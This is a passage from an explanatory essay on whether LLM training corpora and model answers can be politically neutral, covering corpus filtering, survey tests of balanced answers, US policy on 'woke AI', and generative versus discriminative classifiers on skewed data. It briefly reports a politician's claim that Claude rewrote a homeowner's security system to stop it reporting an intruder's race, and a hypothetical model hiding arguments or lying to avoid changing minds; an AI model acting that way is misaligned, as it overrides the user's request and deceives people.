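People can settle what the capital of France is, but they cannot settle disputes about values in the same way. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the question of whether climate change is occurring with whether one favours carbon taxes. Evidence bears on both, but no fact-checker can mark an answer to the second as correct. Existing quality filters cannot replace a judgement of accuracy either, since the GPT-3 filter scored reliable and unreliable news outlets about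 the same.

### The argument that no corpus is neutral

Gururangan and colleagues argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some language ideology, a term from sociolinguistics for the often unspoken assumptions with which people justify ways of using language. A developer who takes newspapers and encyclopaedias as the model of good writing has adopted one. The general argument has three premises:

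1. Every corpus is a selection from what people have said and written.
2. Selection rules correlate with social traits such as class, region and dialect.
3. No standard for judging the result is privileged without a value judgement.

If all three hold, every choice of text favours some writers over others, and a developer can defend a choice as fair only by appealing to values that others may reject.

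### Leaving the crawl alone

Not filtering at all might seem neutral, and there is a decent case for it. The developer never has to decide whose English is good, and anyone can check that no filter was used. It also keeps ordinary writing by and about minorities, which filters discard along with spam. If large models cope well with odd mixtures of text, as Mohri and colleagues suspect, filtering has less benefit to weigh against that harm.

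A web crawl is already a selection, because other people's choices have shaped it. It contains only what people publish on the open web, so it leaves out most conversation and nearly all private messages. Common Crawl gives priority to sites that many other sites link to, so it archives more pages from a widely linked newspaper than from an obscure local forum. Governments also change what text is available to crawl when they block platforms, order posts taken down, or run large networks of news sites.

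An unfiltered crawl also counts every copy of a page as a new page, and copies are very common on the web. In the example, if someone copied B's 100 pages onto eight other sites, B's share of the pool would rise from 10% to 50%. Removing the copies would undo this, but deduplication is itself a selection rule. It assumes that a text shouldn't count more for appearing in more places, and one could reasonably object that a much-reprinted speech should count more.

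Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. This fits the example if the population is the standard, since leaving the crawl alone gives A 90% of the text for 60% of the people. But it helps B compared with applying the filter, which would reduce B's share to 4.3%. So whether inaction favours the stronger side depends on the alternative.

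The better defence of an unfiltered corpus is that it leaves the selection to millions of people who publish and link to web pages, instead of a few engineers at one company. This may be a good reason to prefer it, but it depends on a value judgement about who should decide, and the argument against neutrality is that nobody can avoid such judgements.

### Rules that ignore the writer

Not every selection rule correlates with social traits. A lottery that keeps each page with a probability of one in ten doesn't correlate with anything, except by chance. But it only reproduces the make-up of the pool, which leaves B with about 10% of the corpus.

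Rules that select text by its content are different, because what people write about and how they write vary with who they are. The audits of quality filters and blocklists found such correlations for region, education, dialect and gender identity, although some were weak. So the premise holds for content-based rules in general, but we can't infer from it how large the effect is for a given rule and group.

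A developer who finds a correlation can also correct it. As with languages, filtering each community separately would restore the balance between A and B but not within either community. The developer would also need to know which pages are B's, and such labels can be unreliable, as Deas and colleagues found when they tried to label dialect.

### Choosing the standard

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Fisher and colleagues support it by observing that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are a position like any other. Stray and colleagues note that researchers often test whether a model scores zero on a political quiz or whether its answers match the spread of public opinion, but that no one has argued that either result would be neutral.

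Political philosophers met the same difficulty with the state. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and held that a state could not achieve all three together. He thought neutrality of effect impossible for a state because its schools and other institutions inevitably influence which views people come to hold. A developer choosing training text can likewise apply one rule to everyone (procedure), intend no advantage to any group (aim), or try to leave no group better placed than another (effect). The filter in the example may well be neutral in procedure and aim, but it still cuts B's share by more than half.

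Outsiders can check some of these kinds of neutrality more easily than others. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent and that consequences are uncertain. Procedure is easier to inspect, at least where developers publish it, which may be one reason people so often settle for it.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality is paradoxical, since holding it as an ideal means affirming values such as tolerance and civility. This seems to prove less than they want. The rules of football reflect a view about what makes a good game, but a referee who applies them can still be neutral between the two teams. Similarly, a developer who thinks that people should count equally has made a value judgement, but can then treat A and B neutrally by that standard. The argument shows that somebody has to choose a standard and defend it, but it doesn't support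 the stronger claim, which people sometimes draw from it, that all selections are equally biased.

### Purpose, degree and disclosure

A developer can choose a standard based on what the model is for. Gururangan and colleagues say that the appropriate language ideology depends on the goals of the work. If a model will transcribe hearings in the courts of B's region, the speech in those courts is the obvious standard, and the make-up of the web hardly matters. This works much less well for a general assistant, because its purpose of helping everyone with everything leaves open whether "everyone" means current users, all speakers of the language or all of humanity. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose. A stated purpose can also involve a contestable choice that is easy to miss. A developer who aims for high exam scores has a reason to discard home inspectors'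 pages, but home inspectors could fairly object to that aim.

Others reply that neutrality comes in degrees. Fisher and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that one can depart from complete neutrality "to a greater or lesser extent". Sanger accepts that perfect neutrality towards all cultures and periods is probably impossible in practice, but speaks of neutrality that is "good enough".

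Degrees still have to be measured against a standard, but standards that disagree about the ideal often agree about the direction of a change. Raising B's share from 4.3% to 10% brings the corpus closer to the crawl, to the population and to equal space, so only someone who insists on a single rule for all pages has grounds to object. Raising it from 10% to 40% is more controversial because it moves the corpus away from the crawl, and going from 40% to 50% satisfies only the equal-space standard. A developer could therefore make some corrections with wide support before settling which standard is right.

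A third reply is that developers should disclose how they select text rather than try to make the selection neutral. If a developer published the share of pages its filters kept from each region, topic and dialect, readers could compare the corpus with whatever standard they preferred. Commercial developers publish nothing like this. Disclosure also would not remove the skew. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about biased answers, where a label informs the user but does not remove the harm the content may do.

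### Seeking neutrality in the answers

Most people never see a corpus, and what they care about is how the model answers them. Fisher and colleagues accordingly look for neutrality in models' behaviour, and propose eight techniques to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer:

- The model refuses to respond.
- It avoids the question by offering related information.
- It presents all reasonable viewpoints.
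- It answers with a slant and labels the slant.

The other four apply to whole systems. A developer can give all users much the same answer, match each user with a model that shares their politics, or publish a description of the model's overall slant. Society can also rely on having many models with different leanings.

Fisher and colleagues rate each of these techniques as failing at least one of five criteria: utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. Refusal is safe but unhelpful, and a model that refuses requests from only one side becomes biased as a system. If a model avoids a question about how much to spend on schools by giving the current figure, it may seem to endorse that figure. Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, which raises the same problem as giving views equal space in a corpus.

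In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley proposes a definition of neutrality that people can test by survey, which he calls "maximum equal approval". On a controversial question, the model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say includes their view fairly, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral model is one that never changes anybody's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on how people intend to vote would learn to resist any change of opinion, if necessary by hiding good arguments or lying.

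Stray and colleagues later made this precise. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' average approval of answer y to prompt x. An answer is on the Pareto frontier P(x) if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x).

To test the definition, they used 20 value-laden American disputes, such as abortion and gun control, and 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts. Five models answered each prompt in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote three answers to each prompt, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each. Then 7,434 Americans stated their positions and rated four answers each, without knowing their source. The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5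 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answer and the balanced answer both have a gap of 0.01, but the two sides liked the balanced answer more. Grok's answer is therefore even-handed but not the best even-handed answer available, which is why the definition needs the frontier. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was under 10% lower than its approval of an answer that took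 its side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval dropped by 26%. One participant rejected even-handedness about school vouchers, writing that "There are not two sides of this coin".

Maximum equal approval still requires a value judgement. It gives both sides equal weight regardless of their size, although Stray and colleagues say that one could use proportional weights instead. It also depends on the survey question used to define the sides. Stray and colleagues defend maximum equal approval as a way to keep a source of information that both sides trust, and they don't claim that every model should be neutral. The evidence so far comes from one country and from disputes about values. On a factual dispute, many people on one side might approve only of an answer that contains a falsehood. Stray and colleagues expect the need for the other side's approval to discourage such answers,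 but they have not tested this.

The model and its pretraining corpus were the same in the two GPT rows where the model does not argue a side, but an instruction to give each side a paragraph reduced the gap from 0.12 to 0.01. So a developer can get balanced answers on well-documented American disputes without balancing the corpus, as long as the corpus contains enough of each side's arguments for the model to state them well. If a filter had removed nearly everything that B's members wrote about some local dispute, the same instruction would probably produce a poor paragraph for their side.

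### Political demands for neutrality

American politicians have made neutrality in AI a public issue, but they have mostly discussed outputs. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, contains Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because this rule refers to intentional encoding, an unintended slant picked up from the training corpus would not obviously breach it. Vendors can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and evaluations.

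The order justifies the policy with examples of inaccuracy, including an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* objects that freedom from such "dogmas" has no clear practical meaning, and surely can't mean that algorithms should favour discrimination.

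The order remains in effect, but agencies apply it differently. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contract terms on both principles and lets agencies ask about pretraining where it affects the factuality of outputs. This guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause drops most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. It substitutes a standard of "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure models to answer factually, though the government may still test them for unsolicited ideological content. The Pentagon's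 guidance of 20 October, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, stays closer to the order. It states that compliance is mandatory and supplies model contract language.

In June 2025, Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, posted on X that the company would use a new version of Grok to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. This amounts to weighting by accuracy with a model as the judge. Musk complained that models learn from too much uncorrected rubbish, and few developers would defend keeping plain errors. But Grok learned from the old corpus, so its mistakes could enter the new one, where no other pages would contradict them. Rewriting is also a bigger intervention than filtering because it alters the texts themselves rather than only selecting among them,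 and on a question of values there may be no error to correct.

In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are very secular and progressive, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Without accountability, he said, they will "embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response". As an example, he said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. That claim is about a model's behavior and doesn't by itself implicate the training text.

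Molloy (2026) replied in the *New Republic* article *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance had exempted the one developer "who’s been caught doing it", meaning Musk. The survey by Stray and colleagues partly supports each of them. Default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, as Vance's complaint would suggest. Approval of Grok's answers was nearly even on average, but they leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Neither result shows whether anybody intended the lean, or whether it came from the corpus or from post-training.

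## The argument that generative models tolerate skewed data better

If no corpus can be neutral by every standard, it matters how much harm a skewed one does. According to the tolerance argument, skew harms a large language model less than it would have harmed an older supervised classifier, because the model learns to write like many kinds of people and the prompt can select among them. If this is right, a developer can worry less about the make-up of the corpus and more about how people use the finished model.

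### One label or many writers

In another version of the example with communities A and B, A wrote 95% of a corpus and B wrote 5%. When asked whether guests should take off their shoes indoors, 80% of A's writers say yes, but only 20% of B's do. A supervised classifier that predicts a writer's answer from the question alone must give every writer the same label, and it makes the fewest errors by answering yes. It is then wrong about 20% of A's writers and 80% of B's. More text in the same proportions would not help, because yes would still be the most common answer.

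A generative model has to predict whole documents, which gives it something else to learn. The argument for tolerance runs as follows:

1. Each document comes from a particular writer, so its parts tend to fit together.
2. A model that predicts the next word well must therefore pick up from the words so far what kind of person is writing.
3. It ends up with a separate pattern of answers for each kind of writer instead of one average pattern.
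4. A skewed corpus changes how often the model expects each kind of writer, but not what it expects each kind to write. A prompt that reveals the writer can then override the skew.

The tolerance argument combines claims from several works, and no single work makes all of them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) come closest in *Out of One, Many*, where they argue that GPT-3 contains not "just one bias, but many", and that the right context selects among them. To test this, they gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real participants in American surveys, then had it list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans as that person might. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the lists by real people and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

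Simpler experiments support the idea that a model infers who wrote a text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small model on 10,000 short articles from an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both. The articles were not labelled by author type. After five tokens of a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type, the model wrote as that type 89% of the time. The three types had equal shares of the encyclopaedia, so the experiment did not test how models handle skewed data.

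Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write praise or complaints.

### The mixture formula

Let c be the context (the prompt and any text so far), x a possible continuation, and g a group of writers. The tolerance argument treats the model's output as a mixture:

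p(x | c) = Σ p(g | c) · p(x | g, c), summed over all groups g.

This is the earlier formula for northern and southern writers on the weather, with groups in place of speakers. The weight on group g, p(g | c), is the probability that a member of g is writing, given the context c, and p(x | g, c) is the probability of the continuation x given both the group and the context.

By Bayes' rule, the weight on a group g given a context c is proportional to p(g) · p(c | g), the group's share of the corpus times the probability that one of its members would write that context. If the model has learned each group's writing correctly, a skew in who wrote the corpus affects this weight only through p(g).

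Without context, the example's weights are 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, so the probability of yes is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. If the prompt contains a cue, such as a dialect word, that is 50 times as common in B's writing as in A's, the weights become proportional to 0.95 and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. This puts 72% of the weight on B, and the probability of yes falls to 0.37. The table compares this corpus with one in which A and B have equal shares.

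| How much likelier the cue is in B's text | Weight on B, 95/5 corpus | Yes, 95/5 corpus | Yes, equal corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 5% | 77% | 50% |
| 10 times | 34% | 59% | 25% |
| 50 times | 72% | 37% | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 21% | 20% |

The skew sets the starting odds at 19 to 1 against B, and each cue multiplies the odds in B's favour. Ten independent cues, each only twice as common in B's writing, multiply the odds by 1,024, bringing them to about 54 to 1 in B's favour. Skew should therefore matter most for short prompts with few cues, which are common in practice.

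In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for a simplified world in which each document follows one of many hidden patterns and a prompt gives several examples of one pattern. As the examples accumulate, the weight on every wrong pattern shrinks exponentially, and the prediction approaches the best possible one. The right pattern can start with a small share, as long as it is not zero. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a later result that bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of patterns and τ is the length of the context. Going from ten patterns to a thousand only triples that bound, so a long prompt could in principle pick out quite a specific kind of writer.

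A researcher could also use the formula to correct a model's average answer. If B makes up 40% of the population, the true share of people who say yes is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, not 77%. The researcher could ask the model to answer as a member of each community, then weight the answers by population. Argyle and colleagues call this silicon sampling, and they draw their descriptions of people from a nationally representative survey for this reason. They warn that it works only if the model represents each group accurately, which researchers have to check separately.

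Without a cue, the generative model may have no advantage over the classifier. If software always takes the model's most probable answer, that answer will be yes every time, as it is with the classifier.

### How much comes from being generative

A classifier with access to the same cue would improve too. Suppose that the cue appears in 1% of A's documents and 50% of B's. Out of 10,000 documents, 95 of A's and 250 of B's contain it. Of these, 76 of A's and 50 of B's answer yes, which makes 126 out of 345, or 37%. A classifier trained on the cue together with the question can learn this fraction directly, without any model of how A and B write, and it will answer no whenever the cue appears. Its error rate for B's documents with the cue falls from 80% to 20%. (It now gets 76 of A's 95 wrong.)

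Much of the language model's advantage therefore comes from having more context. An older classifier may take one sentence as input and learn from a few thousand labelled examples that might never include B's dialect word. A language model learns from everything B's writers published, on any subject, and a larger model can retain more of the differences.

Research on images supports this reading, because some non-generative models are also less sensitive to skew. One is CLIP, which learns to match web images with their captions. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that its accuracy on a type of object depends less on how common the object is in the training data than an ordinary classifier's does. More descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts all helped. The training task also helped, because it compares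 each image only with the captions in the current batch, which leaves out many common objects at any one step. When the researchers similarly trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the labels at each step, its bias towards common objects fell to about that of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

*Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason why learning without labels helps. If a dataset has many photographs of two common animals and very few of a third, training with labels rewards a model only for finding what separates the common two. A model trained without labels also learns other ways the photographs vary, some of which may happen to identify the rare animal. In the paper's experiments, imbalance consistently reduced performance less for models trained without labels. But with enough data, models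 trained with labels still scored higher on the original task, so a smaller loss from skew doesn't always mean a better result.

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) makes the most explicit claim about fairness. It reports that a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a billion random public Instagram images, was fairer and less biased than supervised models. This model also learned without labels and without generating images. The training images came from 192 countries, so the broader data may explain the result as much as the method does.

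Generative models can even tolerate bad data less well than classifiers. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, added random errors to the training data of several kinds of model but kept the amount of correct data the same. With half its labels wrong, a classifier trained on 1.28 million photographs was as accurate as before. But a generative image model trained on a smaller collection produced an image of the requested class only 41% of the time, down from 94%.

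Most of that drop is expected from a model that reproduces its data faithfully. If half the images labelled "cat" show something else, such a model will draw a cat about half the time when asked for one. The classifier only has to find the most common label, and the wrong labels are spread over 999 alternatives. Choosing a single label therefore protects well against a minority of wrong labels, although it hurts a minority whose answers really differ.

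Peng and Jin's language model shows the same effect. When they replaced half of the tokens it was trained to predict with random ones, its average error on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, an increase of 0.72. If the model had learned the clean text equally well but gave half its probability to random tokens, the increase would have been ln 2, or 0.69. The model had therefore learned English almost as well as before, although about half of what it wrote by default would have been gibberish. Random errors have no direction, unlike group skew, but in both cases a model can learn something well and still give poor output by default.

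*Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that standard generative image models represent minority classes much worse than their small share of the data would suggest. The mixture formula doesn't predict this extra penalty because it leaves out how well the model learns each group.

### Four separate claims

People who say that large models tolerate skewed data may mean any of four things:

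1. Generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts than discriminative ones.
2. Large models lose little from poor text.
3. Developers and users can steer skew away after pretraining.
4. Minority views come out fairly.

These need different evidence, and a model could easily satisfy one and fail another.

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows. A discriminative classifier learns only the probability of the label given the input, so it can rely on the grass alone if that is enough to separate the labels. A generative classifier compares how probable the whole input is under each label, so it has to account for the cow as well. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) cites earlier findings that generative classifiers can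 do better when data is "scarce, noisy, and imbalanced". A fair test would train both kinds of classifier on the same data at a similar size, then compare their accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails.

Comparisons between large and small models do not meet this standard. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples of a task in its prompt and compared it with two much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the full set of examples. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a test called HANS, where shared words are a misleading clue, GPT-3's accuracy was 2.3 points lower than on the ordinary test, while RoBERTa's was 12.0 points lower. But RoBERTa had scored higher on the ordinary test and still did slightly better on HANS, at 77.1% against 75.3%. On a similar test of whether two sentences mean the same thing,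 GPT-3 scored 73.7% and the smaller models about 40%. Even this difference could come from GPT-3's size or its broader pretraining.

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter out poor text. Testing this requires training models of several sizes with and without that text. Testing the tolerance argument also requires separate results for each group, because the average can improve while one group's results get worse. For example, if B supplies 5% of the test text and A supplies the rest, a change that raises the error on B's text by 0.40 and lowers it on A's by 0.03 still reduces the average error.

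On steering, Mohri and colleagues cite Kenneth Li and colleagues' argument that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Evidence that steering works in general should show that a correction carries over to new subjects and indirect questions, and how much it harms other answers. The harm can be large. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt full of stereotyped examples, then asked it questions about people that the accompanying text did not answer. It correctly declined to guess only 2.6% of the time. Adding an instruction to treat people equally raised this to 96.6%, but lowered accuracy on questions that the text did answer from 97.3% to 51.5%.

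A model that responds readily to its prompt can also pick up a skew from it. In another of their tests, GPT-3 had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. With balanced examples in the prompt, it was 8 points more accurate on sentences that fitted gender stereotypes about jobs than on sentences that went against them. With only stereotyped examples, the gap was 51 points.

The claim that minority views come out fairly is the hardest to establish. Testing it requires comparing the model's answers with those of real members of each group, including how much the members disagree among themselves. It also requires ordinary prompts, since few people state their demographics when they use a model. *Population Fidelity* (2026) finds that models approximate the centre of survey answers but rarely reproduce the pattern of differences between groups, so agreement with the average is weak evidence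 for this claim.

Training a model to imitate people better in general may not do much to help it represent demographic groups faithfully. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model before and after further training on ten billion tokens of human behaviour. The training hardly changed how faithfully the model represented those groups.

### When B's text is missing or thin

The mixture formula describes a model that has already learned how B writes. If the corpus contains nothing by B, p(g) is zero for B, and no cue can raise it, since any number times zero is zero. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the right pattern is among those in the training data, that the examples distinguish it from the others, and that the model has fitted the training data exactly. Real models fit the data only roughly, and least well where text is scarce.

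A model will still answer when a user asks for B's view, and it may draw on what A's writers say about B. The four-word lists that Argyle and colleagues collected from GPT-3 show how misleading this could be. Writing as a strongly Republican conservative, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist, and writing as a very liberal Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. These are plausible imitations of partisans, but a model trained on only one party's text would have little besides such descriptions to use when imitating the other party.

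A stronger cue cannot repair this kind of error. Suppose the corpus contains only A's caricature of B, in which B's members say yes 5% of the time instead of 20%. The more clearly a prompt identifies its writer as a member of B, the closer the model's answer gets to 5%. Context corrects how much weight the model gives a group, but it doesn't correct a false picture of that group. Filters that remove a dialect but leave imitations of it, as Deas and colleagues found in C4, may therefore do more damage than the drop in the group's share suggests.

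The best reply is that a small share of a very large corpus can still be a lot of text. Five per cent of ten trillion tokens is 500 billion, more than GPT-3 was trained on. For a group of that size, B's text is probably enough on subjects that people often write about, and the outcome depends on whether the prompt reveals the writer.

The reply gets weaker as groups and subjects get smaller. If Icelandic made up one token in twenty thousand, it would have 500 million tokens in the same corpus. If one in a million of each group's tokens concerns some local dispute, the larger group has 500,000 tokens about it, while Icelandic has 500, or about a page, which is not much text for learning both sides of an argument. Developers can add text for small groups where it exists.

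### Resnik's objection

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Philip Resnik (2025) raises a problem that would remain even if every group had ample text. He compares three statements about nurses that are all true in present-day America: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two merely happen to be true. It is fine to use blue clothing at work to guess who is a nurse, but it would be offensive to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

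The word "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning, and near "she" because of how society has divided up work. Resnik argues that a model trained only to match such frequencies has no basis for distinguishing the two patterns, so harmful bias results directly from training that works as intended.

Resnik doubts that post-training can solve the problem, because it replaces the biases of many writers with those of far fewer raters, and because norms keep changing. The training procedure also penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained state, since otherwise it may lose useful abilities along with the biases. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pushing in one bulge produces another elsewhere. He suggests that future systems should represent the stable meanings of words separately from what people happen to associate with them.

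This objection to the comparison with classifiers is weaker than it may seem. A classifier trained to recognise nurses from photographs or biographies would learn the same association with women, and would be no better at identifying it as one it shouldn't use. Resnik's argument is therefore relevant mostly to the claims about steering and fair representation. His conclusion also assumes a general-purpose model trained on a huge, unsystematic collection of text. He allows that selected materials might produce less bias, and to that extent his argument supports more careful curation.

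Text probably also gives a model some basis for the distinction. People write about male nurses fairly often but hardly ever about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare, so frequencies partly reflect the difference between a definition and a tendency. People also complain in writing when someone mistakes a female doctor for a nurse, but few object to a guess based on blue scrubs. A model could learn from such passages which inferences people find unacceptable.

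Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but argues that its other outputs may not depend on that distinction. He cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models described African Americans positively but showed prejudice against text in their dialect. He admits that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinction, and that he had trouble finding systematic studies of real-world harm from biased models. Settling whether a model's outputs depend on the distinction would take experiments that change its internal representation of the distinction and check whether its decisions change too.

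A deeper problem is that the tolerance argument depends on the model using the cue, and that use may itself be harmful bias. Resnik first defines bias as acting on prior leanings instead of the input. By that definition, the model that says yes to everybody is as biased as possible, and using the cue makes it less biased. But he then describes harmful bias as the use of information that it is wrong to use, such as a person's ethnicity, and the dialect word supplies this kind of information.

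When someone from B asks about their own community's customs, a model that recognizes their dialect and adjusts its answer is working as the tolerance argument predicts. But if a landlord pastes in a letter from the same person and asks whether the writer would make a good tenant, adjusting the answer to the dialect is discrimination. The mixture formula does not distinguish between the two cases, so the developer has to teach the model the difference in post-training, or the user has to state it in the prompt.

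## Generative and discriminative classifiers compared on skewed data

The claim that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts is easier to test than the rest of the tolerance argument. Several teams have tested it since 2021, and their results conflict.

### Two routes to a label

Let x be an input, such as a photograph or an online comment, and y its label. A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x) directly. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input under each label, and p(y), how common each label is. Bayes' rule then gives

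p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′), summed over all labels y′.

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y).

For text, p(x | y) is a product of next-token probabilities, so a small language model can serve as a generative classifier. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained one by putting a special token for the correct label at the start of each text. They classified a new comment by running the model once with the "toxic" token in front and once with the "not toxic" token, then choosing the label that made the comment more probable.

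Because Bayes' rule is exact, a generative and a discriminative classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities would make the same predictions, including the same errors. Any difference in practice must come from what imperfect models learn from limited data.

### Blond men and worst-group accuracy

A standard test of shortcuts is to classify people's hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs (0.85%) show blond men. Being a man is therefore a strong clue that a person has dark hair, although it has no bearing on the hair colour in a given photograph.

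A standard discriminative classifier labelled 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 41.1%. That group, blond men, is so small that a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still have an average accuracy of 99%.

Li, Kumar and Pathak describe how training leads to this. Early on, the classifier learns to label nearly all men correctly from their gender. Its error on those photographs falls almost to zero, so training makes almost no further adjustments in response to them, and there is little pressure to learn about hair. Only the blond men still produce large errors, and a big network can memorise their 1,387 photographs. In the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the classifier was at least 99.9% accurate on every group in the training data, including blond men, but that accuracy did not carry over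 to new photographs of blond men. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in recent image classifiers, which often scored perfectly on minority groups in training and poorly on new examples.

Developers can reduce the problem without switching to a generative classifier. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) adds a penalty to the training error that limits how extreme the classifier's outputs become, which more than doubled accuracy on blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained the classifier to minimise its error on the worst group instead of its average error. Combined with stopping the training early, this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% but lowered average accuracy by about three points compared with stopping early alone. Training on worst-group error requires group labels in the training data, so this method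 works only against shortcuts the developer already knows about.

### Learning from few examples

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trace the comparison between generative and discriminative classifiers to a 1975 analysis by the statistician Bradley Efron. The best-known comparison is *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001), written when most researchers believed that discriminative classifiers were almost always better. It compares logistic regression, a discriminative method, with naive Bayes, a generative one that treats the features of an input as independent once the label is known.

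Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited training data, logistic regression's error is no higher than that of naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can approach its own lowest error with fewer examples. Under certain conditions, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Going from a thousand features to a million would double the examples needed for naive Bayes and multiply those needed for logistic regression by a thousand. A generative classifier may therefore be better when data is scarce and worse when it is plentiful. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in modern 12-layer networks trained on nine text datasets.

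The result by Ng and Jordan concerns average error on test data with the same make-up as the training data. It therefore doesn't show that faster learning would help a minority group, even though such a group is rather like a small dataset inside a large one.

### Evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak used five benchmarks to test whether generative classifiers tolerate skewed data. Each benchmark includes a harder test in which a shortcut that works on most of the training data fails. In one benchmark, Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes so that most waterbirds appear on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

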